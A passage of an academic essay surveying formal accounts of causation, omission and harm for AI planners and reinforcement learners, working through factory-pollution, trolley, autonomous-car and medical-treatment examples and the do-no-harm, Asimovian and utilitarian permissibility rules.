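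Batusov and Soutchanski could reply that closing switch 2 was what they call a *maintenance cause*, which protects an outcome that has already come about from something that threatens to undo it. Opening switch 1 threatened to leave every switch open, and closing switch 2 prevented this. The reply restores switch 2 to the explanation, but it doesn't remove switch 1 if we have included a placeholder for it. It also leaves out switch 3, although Sarmiento and colleagues set that switch aside in their comparison because the achievement definition can't handle simultaneous actions.

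They also consider a third answer, that switch 2 is a cause and switch 3 isn't because switch 2 closed first. They reject it as a judgement about responsibility, which belongs to Wright's inquiry into proximate cause. Order does matter in the staggered launch, where the earlier factory alone is the cause, because the speaker waste had already polluted the lake before there was any medicine waste. In the circuit, neither switch affected the victim until the source came on, and by then both were closed. The NESS answer therefore seems the best one for the circuit.

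Maintenance causes can still be useful for harms that last. Suppose someone locks the village's water plant after the outage begins, and the lock keeps a repair crew from restoring the water. Locking the plant didn't start the outage, so it is neither an achievement cause nor a NESS-cause of the missing water. But it prevented the repair, so it helps explain why the village still has no water a week later.

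## Omissions, enabled choices and the actions an agent could have taken

If nobody locks the water plant but the repair crew stays at home, the outage lasts just as long, and no action in the history explains why. The NESS search and the achievement definition find only events in the history, so they also miss a technician who could have repaired the treatment plant before the factories started. To include the technician, a model needs a rule for when not doing something counts as an event.

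### When not acting is an omission

Under Berreby and colleagues' rule, an agent omits an action at a given step if the action's preconditions hold, no higher-priority event overrides it, and the agent doesn't perform it. An agent can't omit an impossible action, so a technician without the necessary spare part doesn't omit the repair. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) uses a broader definition, ¬Does(a, b), which means that agent a doesn't do b. Under that definition, a technician who doesn't do the repair omits it, whether or not they have the part.

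Berreby and colleagues treat every omission as the omission of a particular action, and an idle technician omits every action available to them in the model. An omission leaves the state as it was, but its causal effects are the opposite of the action's. Repairing the treatment plant would make "treatment plant broken" false, so omitting the repair counts as making it true. If the medicine factory is launching at the same time, the omission is a cause of both the discharge and the outage.

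This only works if actions never make true what is already true. The launches in the factory model have no preconditions, so an agent that launched the medicines at step 0 would omit a second launch at step 1, and the program would treat that omission as removing the medicine waste. We can prevent this by allowing each launch only if its waste isn't there yet. Another rule makes an action unavailable at the step after the agent omits it, so that the same omission doesn't recur at every step. As a side effect, a technician who omits the repair at step 0 can't do it at step 1.

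The definition also produces many causes. If every villager had the tools and skills to repair the treatment plant, every villager's failure to repair it counts as a cause. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are causes, and in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock express the rival views through the normality rankings that decide which contingencies count. Someone who thinks omissions are never causes can rank not acting as more normal than acting, so that a world in which somebody repairs the plant never counts. Someone who thinks it depends on norms can say that not repairing the plant was normal for the villagers but abnormal for the technician, whose job it was, so only the technician's omission is a cause.

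If the agents share a plan, the plan can supply the norm by specifying who should perform which task. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2020) explains a team's failure by the assigned tasks that agents were unwilling to perform.

### Causing an event and enabling a choice

Berreby and colleagues distinguish four relations, depending on whether an event brings about or blocks what comes next, and on whether what comes next happens automatically or requires a decision. A decision can be an action or an omission.

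| What comes next | The event makes a precondition true | The event removes a precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic event | causes | prevents |
| Agent's decision | enables | excludes |

If the treatment plant is broken, the medicine launch causes the discharge, and a timely repair prevents it. Delivering a spare part to the technician enables the repair, or enables its omission if the technician leaves the part in its box. Using up the last spare part elsewhere excludes the repair, and also excludes its omission because the technician no longer has a choice.

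An event prevents or excludes something only if all the other preconditions hold. We wouldn't say that stopping a car prevented a collision if nobody was on the road. But the program checks only the preconditions of the final event, so it would count the repair as preventing a water-plant fault even if the medicine factory never launched and there was no waste to treat.

Causing is treated separately from enabling because other agents make their own choices. If John harms Sam, John causes the harm. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. A chain of causes can run through any number of automatic events, but it stops at Pat's decision. According to Berreby and colleagues, we can't be fully causally responsible for what others choose, although the law may hold us responsible for it.

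Michael Moore, like Hart and Honoré, holds that merely enabling someone else's wrong isn't causing it, whereas the legal philosopher John Gardner regards complicity as a way of causing. Berreby and colleagues show that adopting Gardner's view takes only one extra rule: if an event enables a decision and the decision causes an outcome, the event causes the outcome too. In the example, John would then be a cause of the harm to Sam.

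### Four questions about the alternatives

Once a decision stands in one of these relations to an outcome, Berreby and colleagues test it against alternative scenarios. These share the actual history up to the decision and can differ afterwards. For a decision that caused the outcome, the tests are:

- **Counterfactual validity:** the outcome disappears if we reverse the decision and keep all other actions that are still possible.
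- **Cruciality:** the outcome occurs in no scenario without the decision, so nothing else could have led to it.
- **Extrinsic necessity:** the outcome occurs in every scenario without the decision, so it was unavoidable anyway.
- **Elicited necessity:** the outcome occurs in every scenario with the decision, so the decision made it unavoidable.

We have to adapt the model slightly to apply the tests to the factories. Preconditions can't contain "or", and the causal rules don't check whether an effect was already true, so we replace the discharge with the two crossing events from the Halpern-Pearl model. The program also allows only one decision per step, which rules out the joint launch, but we can apply the definitions by hand.

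Suppose the two factory agents and the technician each have one chance to act, and a repair would be in time to treat the medicine factory's waste. The village loses its water if the speaker factory launches, or if the medicine factory launches and the technician doesn't make the repair.

| Decision | Would the outage have happened without it? | Could something else have led to the outage? | Was the outage unavoidable anyway? | Did the decision make it unavoidable? |
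|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker launch (joint or staggered) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Medicine launch or omitted repair (joint) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Medicine launch or omitted repair (speaker factory doesn't launch) | no | yes | no | no |
| Medicine launch or omitted repair (joint, but a timer starts the speaker factory) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The staggered launch appears only in the top row because neither the medicine launch nor the omitted repair caused the outage in that case. In the third row, the speaker launch is the other way the outage could have happened. If the speaker factory had closed permanently, the medicine launch and the omitted repair would both have been crucial.

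In the joint launch, the NESS test gives both launches the same status, but the tests on alternatives distinguish them. Only the speaker launch made the outage unavoidable, since its waste doesn't pass through the treatment plant and no repair could have stopped it. Berreby and colleagues think that making an outcome unavoidable tends to increase an agent's responsibility. They also use their tests to express Emiliano Lorini and colleagues' definition of active responsibility, which requires that the agent made an otherwise avoidable outcome unavoidable. The speaker agent meets this definition and the medicine agent doesn't, but both would meet it if the model had no repair action, because the medicine launch would then also have made the outage unavoidable.

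The verdict in the bottom row depends on whose behaviour the modeller treats as a choice. The factories start at the same time as in the ordinary joint launch, but a timer has replaced the speaker agent, so the outage would have happened whatever the medicine agent did. None of the definitions in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) makes an agent causally responsible for an outcome that occurs in every possible joint plan, so all of them would clear the medicine agent. Berreby and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that we might not hold a driver fully liable for hitting a jaywalker whom the next car would have hit anyway, but they don't let a mob member excuse a murder by saying that another member would have committed it. Their caution seems right, especially since replacing one agent with a timer shouldn't change what another agent did.

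### Doing nothing, doing something else and doing the best

The tests above concern a single decision. To judge a whole plan, we also have to choose which alternatives to compare it with. The do-no-harm rule compares the plan with shortened versions of itself, in which the planner does less or nothing. Lindner and colleagues also formalise two rules that depend on everything the planner could have done.

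The Asimovian rule takes its name from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A plan π is permissible if and only if:

for every harmful fact *f* that holds in the final state of π, *f* also holds in the final state of every alternative plan.

The utilitarian rule adds up the utilities of all the facts in a state *s* to get its total utility u(*s*). If π ends in state *s*ₙ, it is permissible if and only if:

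u(*s*ₙ) ≥ u(*s*′) for every reachable state *s*′.

Suppose a planner runs the medicine factory while the speaker factory stays shut. Two facts are harmful. "The village has no water" has utility −3, and "the patients have no medicines", which is true until the factory launches, has utility −5. Everything else has utility zero.

| Plan | Harm at the end | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with any available plan (Asimovian) | Compared with the best available plan (utilitarian) |
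|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No repair possible* | | | | |
| Do nothing | no medicines | passes | fails | fails |
| Launch | no water | fails | fails | passes |
| *Repair possible* | | | | |
| Do nothing | no medicines | passes | fails | fails |
| Launch | no water | fails | fails | fails |
| Repair, then launch | none | passes | passes | passes |

When no repair is possible, both plans break the Asimovian rule, because each ends in a harm that the other avoids. Lindner and colleagues find the same in the trolley problem, where someone dies either way. The rule applies to each harm separately, so it permits a plan only if that plan avoids every harm that some plan avoids. The factory has such a plan when a repair is possible, but otherwise the rule gives a planner no guidance.

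The utilitarian rule always permits something, because at least one reachable state must have the highest utility, although that state may not be the one the planner's user asked for. In the trolley problem, Lindner and colleagues give each survivor a utility of 1 and each death −1. Pulling the lever yields 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent must pull it. The drawback is that the modeller has to put a number on every harm. If we swapped the utilities of water and medicines, the rule would forbid the launch when no repair is possible.

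A rule that compares a plan with doing nothing doesn't have to weigh one harm against another, but its verdict depends on what happens when the planner does nothing. If the medicine factory runs until somebody switches it off, doing nothing pollutes the lake, yet the rule still permits it. The other two rules avoid this problem because they treat inaction as one option among many, but their verdicts depend on which actions are available. Under the utilitarian rule, for example, a permissible launch becomes impermissible when the planner is given a repair action.

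### Why these rules are harder to check

Every plan that satisfies the Asimovian rule also satisfies the do-no-harm rule. If we delete some actions from a plan and skip any that become impossible, what remains is something the planner could have done. So if no available plan avoids a harm, no shortened version avoids it either. This argument works only if we count alternatives that miss the planner's goal, since deleting actions will often do that. Lindner and colleagues define a plan as something that reaches the goal, but their proofs clearly allow alternatives that don't. A plan can satisfy the do-no-harm rule without satisfying the Asimovian rule. Doing nothing always satisfies the do-no-harm rule, but it breaks the Asimovian rule if the planner could have prevented the harm.

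Looking at every alternative makes checking harder. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking either the Asimovian or the utilitarian rule is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. It contains co-NP, the class of the do-no-harm problem, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

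The difference comes from the length of the alternatives. A shortened plan is never longer than the original, so it is quick to run. But a model with *n* true-or-false fluents has up to 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan that avoids a harm may have to pass through a large share of them, so writing it out could take exponential space. A search that guesses one action at a time needs to store only the current state and the number of steps so far, and a standard theorem shows that a systematic search can replace the guessing and still use polynomial memory. For the Asimovian rule, we run this search once for each harmful fact in the final state. For the utilitarian rule, we search for a state with higher utility.

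Lindner and colleagues show that the problems are at least as hard as any in PSPACE by turning ordinary planning, which is PSPACE-complete, into a question about permissibility. For the Asimovian rule, they take a planning problem whose goal is a single fact that is false at the start, and mark the absence of that fact as harmful. The empty plan then breaks the rule exactly when some plan achieves the goal.

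The proof for the utilitarian rule takes any planning problem and adds two facts, each with a utility of 1. One action makes the first fact true at any time, and another makes the second fact true only if the original goal holds. A plan that consists of the first action alone has a utility of 1, and it breaks the rule exactly when the planner could have reached the original goal and made both facts true. Checking even a plan with one action or none can therefore be as hard as planning itself.

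### Whether doing harm is worse than allowing it

The choice between these rules depends partly on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, an old dispute in ethics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* surveys. In a pair of cases from the philosopher James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones, who planned to do the same, finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Smith behaves no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing isn't in itself worse than letting die. Shelly Kagan also rejects the distinction, but points out that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a factor can matter in some pairs of cases but not others.

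Jonathan Bennett's argument seems better. He argues that someone who could have prevented a harm is in a quite different position from someone who had nothing to do with it. The harm is a consequence of how the bystander used their ability to act, so it bears on whether they acted well. This is his reply to people who defend standing by, who often reason that the harm would have happened even if they hadn't existed, so they are no more responsible for it than if they had been absent. On Bennett's view, the technician needs as much justification for omitting the repair as for breaking the plant.

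On the other side, Warren Quinn argues that people's rights against harm must be stronger than their rights to help if their bodies are to be their own. If others may kill someone whenever they stand to gain more than he loses, he has no real say over his body, which in effect belongs to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that we could give people a say by ranking rights in some other way, and that Quinn doesn't explain why rights against harm should come first. Fiona Woollard tries to fill this gap by arguing that for a body or belongings to be someone's own, others must not damage them, and morality must not require the owner to make them available whenever somebody else needs them. The first condition supports a rule against doing harm, and the second supports a permission to allow it.

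In Frances Kamm's version of the trolley problem, there are five people on each track. A planner that follows the utilitarian rule may either turn the trolley or leave it, because the two options have equal utility. Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not turn the trolley, and the do-no-harm rule also forbids it.

Someone who sides with Bennett needs a rule that gives inaction no special status. The utilitarian rule is one, and so is the Asimovian rule in cases where it permits at least one option. Quinn's side needs a formal difference between acting and not acting. Defining it by what would have happened if the agent had done nothing has the same weakness as the but-for test. In an example by Howard-Snyder, an SS officer tortures someone to death, but a colleague would have done the same at the same time if the officer had stayed at home. By this test the officer merely allowed the death,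 and in the joint launch each factory merely allowed the outage. Quinn's side therefore does better with a causal test that works from the trace and records whether each cause was an action or an omission. The relations of Berreby and colleagues do this, and the modeller decides how much the difference matters.

Labelling each cause doesn't settle every case. Quinn describes a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone on the tracks but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn counts this as killing, since the train's motion serves the passenger's purpose. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that keeps a polluting factory running, even if the model represents the failure to switch it off as an omission.

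Cases in which an agent removes a protection are also hard to classify. Jeff McMahan thinks that an enemy who pulls a firefighter's net from under a falling man kills him, whereas someone who cancels a donation that would have saved a village allows the deaths. He considers who provided the protection, whether it would have continued without that person and whether it was already working. Under Berreby and colleagues' definition, an agent that shuts down a working treatment plant causes the discharge, whoever owns the plant. A modeller who agrees with McMahan would therefore have to add a record of who provided the plant.

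It is also unclear which reasons for permitting an agent to allow harm apply to machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm argues that reasons based on the victim's moral status may apply to machines as they do to people, but that reasons based on the agent's personal point of view may not if the machine lacks subjective experience. If she is right, a planner would have as much reason as a person not to pollute the lake, but less excuse for leaving the treatment plant broken.

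## Deciding what counts as a harm

Every test so far starts from facts that the modeller has marked as harmful. But the mark doesn't specify who suffers from a fact or whether they end up worse off. Suppose a villager with a serious illness loses her tap water when the medicine factory launches, but gets the medicine that keeps her alive. With the utilities used earlier, −3 for no water and −5 for no medicines, the launch leaves her better off. Her neighbour has his own well and loses nothing. A planner that follows the do-no-harm rule would reject the launch even if every villager were in one of these two situations.

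### Worse off than what?

The best-known answer in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, state it with a variable O for the outcome and a utility function u, usually that of the person concerned. X = x harms the person if, for some alternative x′:

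- **C1.** X = x and O = o actually happened.
- **C2.** If X had been x′, the outcome would have been o′.
- **C3.** u(o) < u(o′).

This gives sensible answers for the two villagers, but C1 and C2 amount to the but-for test, so the account fails in the same cases. At step 5 of the staggered launch, the villagers would be no better off without the speaker launch, and in the joint launch, removing either launch alone would never leave them better off. Beckers and colleagues give a starker example, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. On the comparative account, the bombing harmed none of the refugees.

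The philosopher Ben Bradley regards two problems for theories of harm as very serious: preemption, and how to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. As an example of the second, suppose Batman thinks about giving Robin some golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it sounds odd to say that Batman harmed him. Bradley concludes that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved notions.

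### A default and a better alternative

Beckers and colleagues handle preemption by using the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of causation. They handle the golf clubs example by adding a default utility *d*, and an outcome can count as a harm only if its utility is below *d*.

They also make causation contrastive. They ask whether X = x *rather than* x′ caused the outcome o *rather than* o′. This is so if changing X to x′, while holding some other variables at their actual values, produces exactly o′. X = x then harms a person if:

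- **H1.** u(o) < *d*.
- **H2.** For some x′ and o′, X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

It *strictly* harms the person if, for the same x′, a further condition holds:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would have led to with nothing held fixed.

In the factory example, let a villager's utility be 1 with water and 0 without, and let the default be 1. In the staggered launch, the speaker launch caused the outage under the modified definition, so it harmed the villager. The harm is also strict, because without that launch, and with nothing held fixed, the villager would have been no worse off. The medicine launch did not cause the outage, so it did no harm.

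The result for the joint launch is less satisfactory. Under the modified definition, only the pair of launches is a cause, so neither launch alone harmed anyone. Beckers and colleagues say that most of their analysis would work with other definitions of causation in causal models, and a definition that counts each launch as a cause would avoid this result.

Whether Batman harmed Robin by not giving him golf clubs depends on the default. If Robin had no reason to expect clubs, the default is that he has none, and H1 fails. If he has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a new set every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs, and Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. An American waiter who gets no tip has lost income he could count on, but a waiter in a country where nobody expects tips hasn't lost anything he could count on. The causal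 structure is the same in all these cases, so only the default distinguishes them.

They give no recipe for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as a strength. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanising them may have different defaults in mind. This describes such disputes well, but it leaves the modeller with the hard task of choosing a default. Before a program can compute whether the medicine factory harms its patients by staying shut, somebody must decide what the patients were entitled to expect.

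The definition needs H2 as well as the default. Some operations can give only temporary relief, so even a successful one leaves the patient in worse health than the default of good health. It would be strange to say that the surgeon harmed the patient if nothing better was possible.

### The car and the safety fence

An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it within 8 seconds. It could alert its driver, Bob, but the system's standard allows drivers 10 seconds to react. It steers into the safety fence instead. This injures Bob, but less severely than the collision would have. Beckers and colleagues assign a utility of 1 to no injury, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to hitting the other car.

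Suppose the system could only steer into the fence or do nothing. The collision never happened, so we can hold that fact fixed. With that fact fixed, Bob would have been unhurt if the car had done nothing. Steering into the fence rather than doing nothing therefore caused him to be injured rather than unhurt, and with a default of 1, the car harmed him. But with nothing held fixed, doing nothing would have led to the collision, so H3 fails and the harm isn't strict. The manufacturer can admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified.

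Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle and back into his lane. This adds a third action to the model, alerting Bob. If he is right, that action would have led to a utility of 1, so H3 holds for that alternative and the car strictly harmed him.

| Actions in the model | Default | Did the car harm Bob? | Strictly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence; do nothing | no injury (1) | yes | no |
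| Fence; do nothing; alert Bob, who reacts too late | no injury (1) | yes | no |
| Fence; do nothing; alert Bob, who avoids the crash | no injury (1) | yes | yes |
| Any of these | injury at the fence (0.5) | no | no |

Beckers and colleagues discuss only the default of no injury. The last row follows from H1, since 0.5 isn't below 0.5. A manufacturer might defend the default in that row by arguing that nobody so close to a stationary car can expect to escape unhurt. But under that default, the car wouldn't count as having harmed Bob even if a simple alert would have saved him from any injury, which is a good reason to reject it.

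The top row relies on an impossible situation in which the car does nothing, the road is blocked and no collision follows. Sarmiento and colleagues object to such contingencies. Here, however, H3 reintroduces what would really have happened, and "harmed, but perhaps justifiably" seems a fair description of Bob's injury.

The list of actions is more troubling, because a manufacturer that never builds in the option of alerting the driver can say that its car had only two choices and so escape a finding of strict harm. The designers chose that list, so a dispute about the car's design should include the options they left out.

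### From whether to how much

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* only settles whether there was harm. In a follow-up, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), the amount of harm relative to one contrast is

max(0, min(*d*, u(o′)) − u(o)),

and the total is the largest such amount over all the contrasts that satisfy the causal condition. With a default of 1, the harm to Bob is 0.5. Capping the comparison at *d* means that missing out on a windfall doesn't make a harm any larger.

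Adding up expected harms over many people is harder to justify. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same total expected harm as one that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm, yet people find it much more troubling to single out a victim. We would also judge a policy that harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 differently if all the victims came from one poor minority. Beckers and colleagues consider giving some probabilities more weight than others, but no single weighting fits every case, because people sometimes exaggerate small risks and sometimes ignore them.

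### Patients who would otherwise have lived

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the comparative account and turn it into a statistic. An agent takes action *a* in context *x*, and outcome *y* follows. Let *ā* be a default action chosen for comparison, and Y(*ā*) the outcome it would have had in the same case. The harm is

h(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(Y(*ā*) = *y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, U(*ā*, *x*, *y′*) − U(*a*, *x*, *y*)},

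where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *y′*. Each one contributes its probability, given what actually happened, times the amount by which it would have been better. Outcomes that would have been worse contribute nothing to the harm, but a matching formula counts them as benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. In their model, whether a patient would recover untreated is independent of how they respond to either treatment.

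| Compared with no treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Recover, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0% | 10% |

For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 30 points, which equals the improvement over the 50% recovery rate without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general, so an agent that maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. Such an agent has no reason to prefer treatment 1, although the researchers say doctors systematically do.

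"Counterfactual Harm" calls an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. The paper then proves that, for any objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, under mild conditions the relation between actions and outcomes can change so that maximising the objective permits a strictly harmful action, even after retraining. This result covers most standard machine learning, as well as objectives that penalise risk. In one example, a risk-averse assistant would rather cancel its user's investment than make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, because it can't tell losses it causes from ordinary market losses.

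The abstract describes such algorithms as "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after some changes, but the definitions don't support a claim that strong. An objective counts as harmful if at least one policy that maximises it is harmful. If the objective is the user's own expected utility, a strictly harmful choice can at most tie for best, as treatment 2 does, so the agent might choose treatment 1 instead.

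Near-ties may matter more in practice than exact ties, which are rare. Richens and colleagues examine a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, and measure harm against a dose of zero. A dose slightly below the most effective one cuts the expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. They find such doses by having the agent maximise U − λh, where λ is the extra weight given to harm.

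### Which comparison to make

Beckers and colleagues agree that treatment 1 is less harmful, but they calculate that it harms 16% of patients and that treatment 2 harms 20%. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients, and treatment 2 would have cured four fifths of them, which gives 16%. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, including some whom the disease would have killed anyway. Richens and colleagues leave these patients, who are another case of preemption, out of their 10%.

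Beckers and colleagues object to comparing each treatment only with no treatment, because this ignores the other treatment. Richens and colleagues reply that medical researchers normally measure harm against a placebo. If treatment 1 fails where treatment 2 would have worked, we would usually call treatment 1 less effective, not harmful. This seems right for judging a drug, but comparing with the best option makes more sense for judging a doctor who knew which patients needed treatment 2, as Richens and colleagues accept.

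There is another objection to using a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula compares the action with itself, so the result is no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is a baseline and needn't be the right thing to do. Someone who wants to know whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no drug. The answer is fair, but it means each question about harm needs its own baseline, much as Beckers and colleagues need a default utility.

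Preemption is the hardest case for Richens and colleagues, because their basic formula relies on the but-for test. They therefore allow the user to exclude some causal routes. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have, we leave out the theft's effect on Eve, and the theft then counts as a harm. The same method would work for the speaker launch if we left out its effect on when the medicine waste crosses the threshold.

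Beckers and colleagues complain that the modeller has no guidance on which routes to exclude. Richens and colleagues say this is normal in causal statistics, where users specify which effect they want to measure. However, their own examples support the complaint. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief from taking $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death. The two stories have the same causal model, but Richens and colleagues exclude the route through the second agent only in the first, because the act seems harmful only there. A planner would need a rule for this choice, and they don't offer one.

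Beckers and colleagues' definition also has counterexamples. In one, a soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue attempt would have saved the soldier, so the definition implies that the officer harmed him, even though he would have died either way. In another example, Alice has no duty to give Bob a golf club, but Eve robs him because he isn't holding one. If the default is high enough for Eve's robbery to count as a harm, then so does Alice's decision to keep her club.

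These are real difficulties, especially the soldier example, because we also identify the speaker launch as a cause by holding a fact fixed in this way. But in both stories the harm results from another person's decision. Berreby and colleagues distinguish causing an event from enabling a choice. Under that distinction, the officer and Alice probably did not cause the harm, since a chain of causes stops at the sniper's decision to shoot and at Eve's decision to rob. Neither definition of harm includes this distinction.

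### What survival rates leave open

The figure of 10% for treatment 2 comes from the assumed model, and no trial could have measured it. A trial measures how many people survive with and without a treatment, but no patient can be observed both ways. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, compared with 50% of untreated patients. Given those rates, the share of patients who would have lived untreated but were killed by the treatment could be anything from 0% to 20%.

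*Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) describes a measure called *interventionist* harm, which avoids the problem. It compares average utilities under each treatment, which a trial can estimate, and doesn't depend on what would have happened to the same person. But on this measure treatments 1 and 2 are equally harmless. According to *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), a rational patient could hold either notion of harm, each with its own expected utility to maximise.

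The same gap limits what we can learn by watching an agent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an agent chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will be best, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. They prove that an observer still can't infer from behaviour alone how harmful the agent's decisions are according to that model. The treatments suggest why. In one internal model, the drug might kill patients who would have recovered, while in another it might kill only patients who would have died anyway. If both models predict the same survival rates, an agent that maximises survival behaves the same way with either.

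The agent's future choices can also be uncertain. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients. Doctors then give everyone another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match all the earlier data. One predicts average outcomes of 0.2 and 0.8 for the two treatments, and the other predicts 0.8 and 0.4, so the system's choice depends on which model it has.

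A planner with a deterministic action model can rerun the same case with a different action and calculate what would have happened to the same villagers. The result is only as accurate as the model, but it doesn't have to be inferred from averages.

### Limiting the rate of harm during learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that maximise total reward over time. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty for harm to individuals. They illustrate the need for it with four imaginary patients who each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases it leaves patients worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication the second time lowers the total to 29 and cuts the share of cases with harm to a quarter.

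For a person in state *x*, the harm rate HR(*x*; *a*, *a′*) is the probability that action *a* has a worse immediate outcome than a reference action *a′*. The agent's reward for an action becomes

outcome − β · HR(*x*; *a*, *a′*),

where a larger β makes the agent more cautious. Since no data can reveal how one person's outcomes under two actions are related, Li and colleagues assume a statistical form for the relation, with a correlation ρ that the user sets. If *a* is better on average, a higher ρ implies a lower harm rate. They recommend trying a range of values.

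The method first estimates the mean and variance of the outcome for each state and action, uses them to calculate harm rates, and subtracts the penalty from every recorded outcome. It then runs a standard algorithm on the adjusted records to learn the long-term value of each action. In simulations with 1,000 individuals over 20 steps, the resulting policy did the least harm of the four that Li and colleagues compared.

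They also tested the method on HIV treatment, using monthly records of 8,916 synthetic patients over five years. The agent chose among four drug combinations, one of which was the reference. With ρ set to 0, the results were:

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments in the records | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| Learned without a penalty | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Learned with β = 3 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
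| Learned with β = 5 | 5.112 | 8.1% |
| Learned with β = 7 | 5.095 | 6.5% |

Across the settings of β and ρ that Li and colleagues tried, the penalty reduced the harm rate by between a half and three quarters, and the average outcome by 6% to 19%. These estimates come from reweighted records of synthetic patients, so they are weak evidence of how real patients would fare. The policy learned without a penalty has a harm rate of 26.8% for every value of ρ, although the formula for the harm rate depends on ρ. This suggests that Li and colleagues used one fixed value of ρ to evaluate the policies. If so, the results show how ρ affects what the agent learns, but not how far the true harm rates might be from those reported.

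The harm rate covers only the immediate outcome at each step. If a drug helps this month and does damage next year, the damage lowers the total outcome but never counts as harm. Like the comparative account, the method also has trouble with overdetermination. If the speaker factory's agent learned from months in which the medicine factory always launched at the same time, the village would lose its water whatever the agent did, so launching would incur no penalty for the outage.

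## Ruling plans in or out by the harm they cause

An agent with a penalty like the one Li and colleagues use will still harm someone if the reward is large enough. Planning researchers more often turn causal findings into constraints, which a plan either satisfies or breaks. The do-no-harm rule is one such constraint, and many people would find it too strict. It forbids pulling the lever in the trolley problem, and it also forbids pushing a big man off a bridge to stop the trolley with his body, as a bystander does in the footbridge version. Many people would pull the lever but wouldn't push the man. One explanation is that the big man's death is a means of saving the five people on the main track, whereas the death on the side track is only a side effect.

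### Deleting the harm but keeping the action

Lindner and colleagues turn this explanation into a test. Instead of deleting whole actions, as the do-no-harm rule does, the new test deletes only the harmful effect, keeps the rest of the action and runs the plan again. If the goal no longer comes about, the harm was a means to it. More exactly, if a plan π achieves a goal fact *g*, then a fact *m* is a means to *g* if and only if:

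there is a set of actions in π such that, if we delete the effect *m* from those actions, *g* is false in the final state.

The do-no-instrumental-harm rule permits the plan π if and only if no harmful fact in its final state is a means to any part of the goal. The results for the two dilemmas are as follows.

| | Trolley | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pull: moves the lever to the other side | push: changes the big man from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track" |
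| Timed events | the trolley takes the track that the lever selects, then kills whoever is on it | the trolley kills the five if the man is still on the bridge |
| Goal | the five are alive | the five are alive |
| Goal after deleting the man's death | still true | false |
| Verdict | side effect, so permitted | means, so forbidden |

The footbridge verdict depends on how the model describes the big man. One variable records both where he is and whether he is alive, so deleting "dead on the track" puts him back on the bridge, and the trolley kills the five. But his body, not his death, stops the trolley. If the modeller used separate variables for his position and his survival, deleting his death would leave him alive on the track. The trolley would still stop, and the test would class his death as a side effect. Philosophers have long discussed this difficulty as the problem of closeness.

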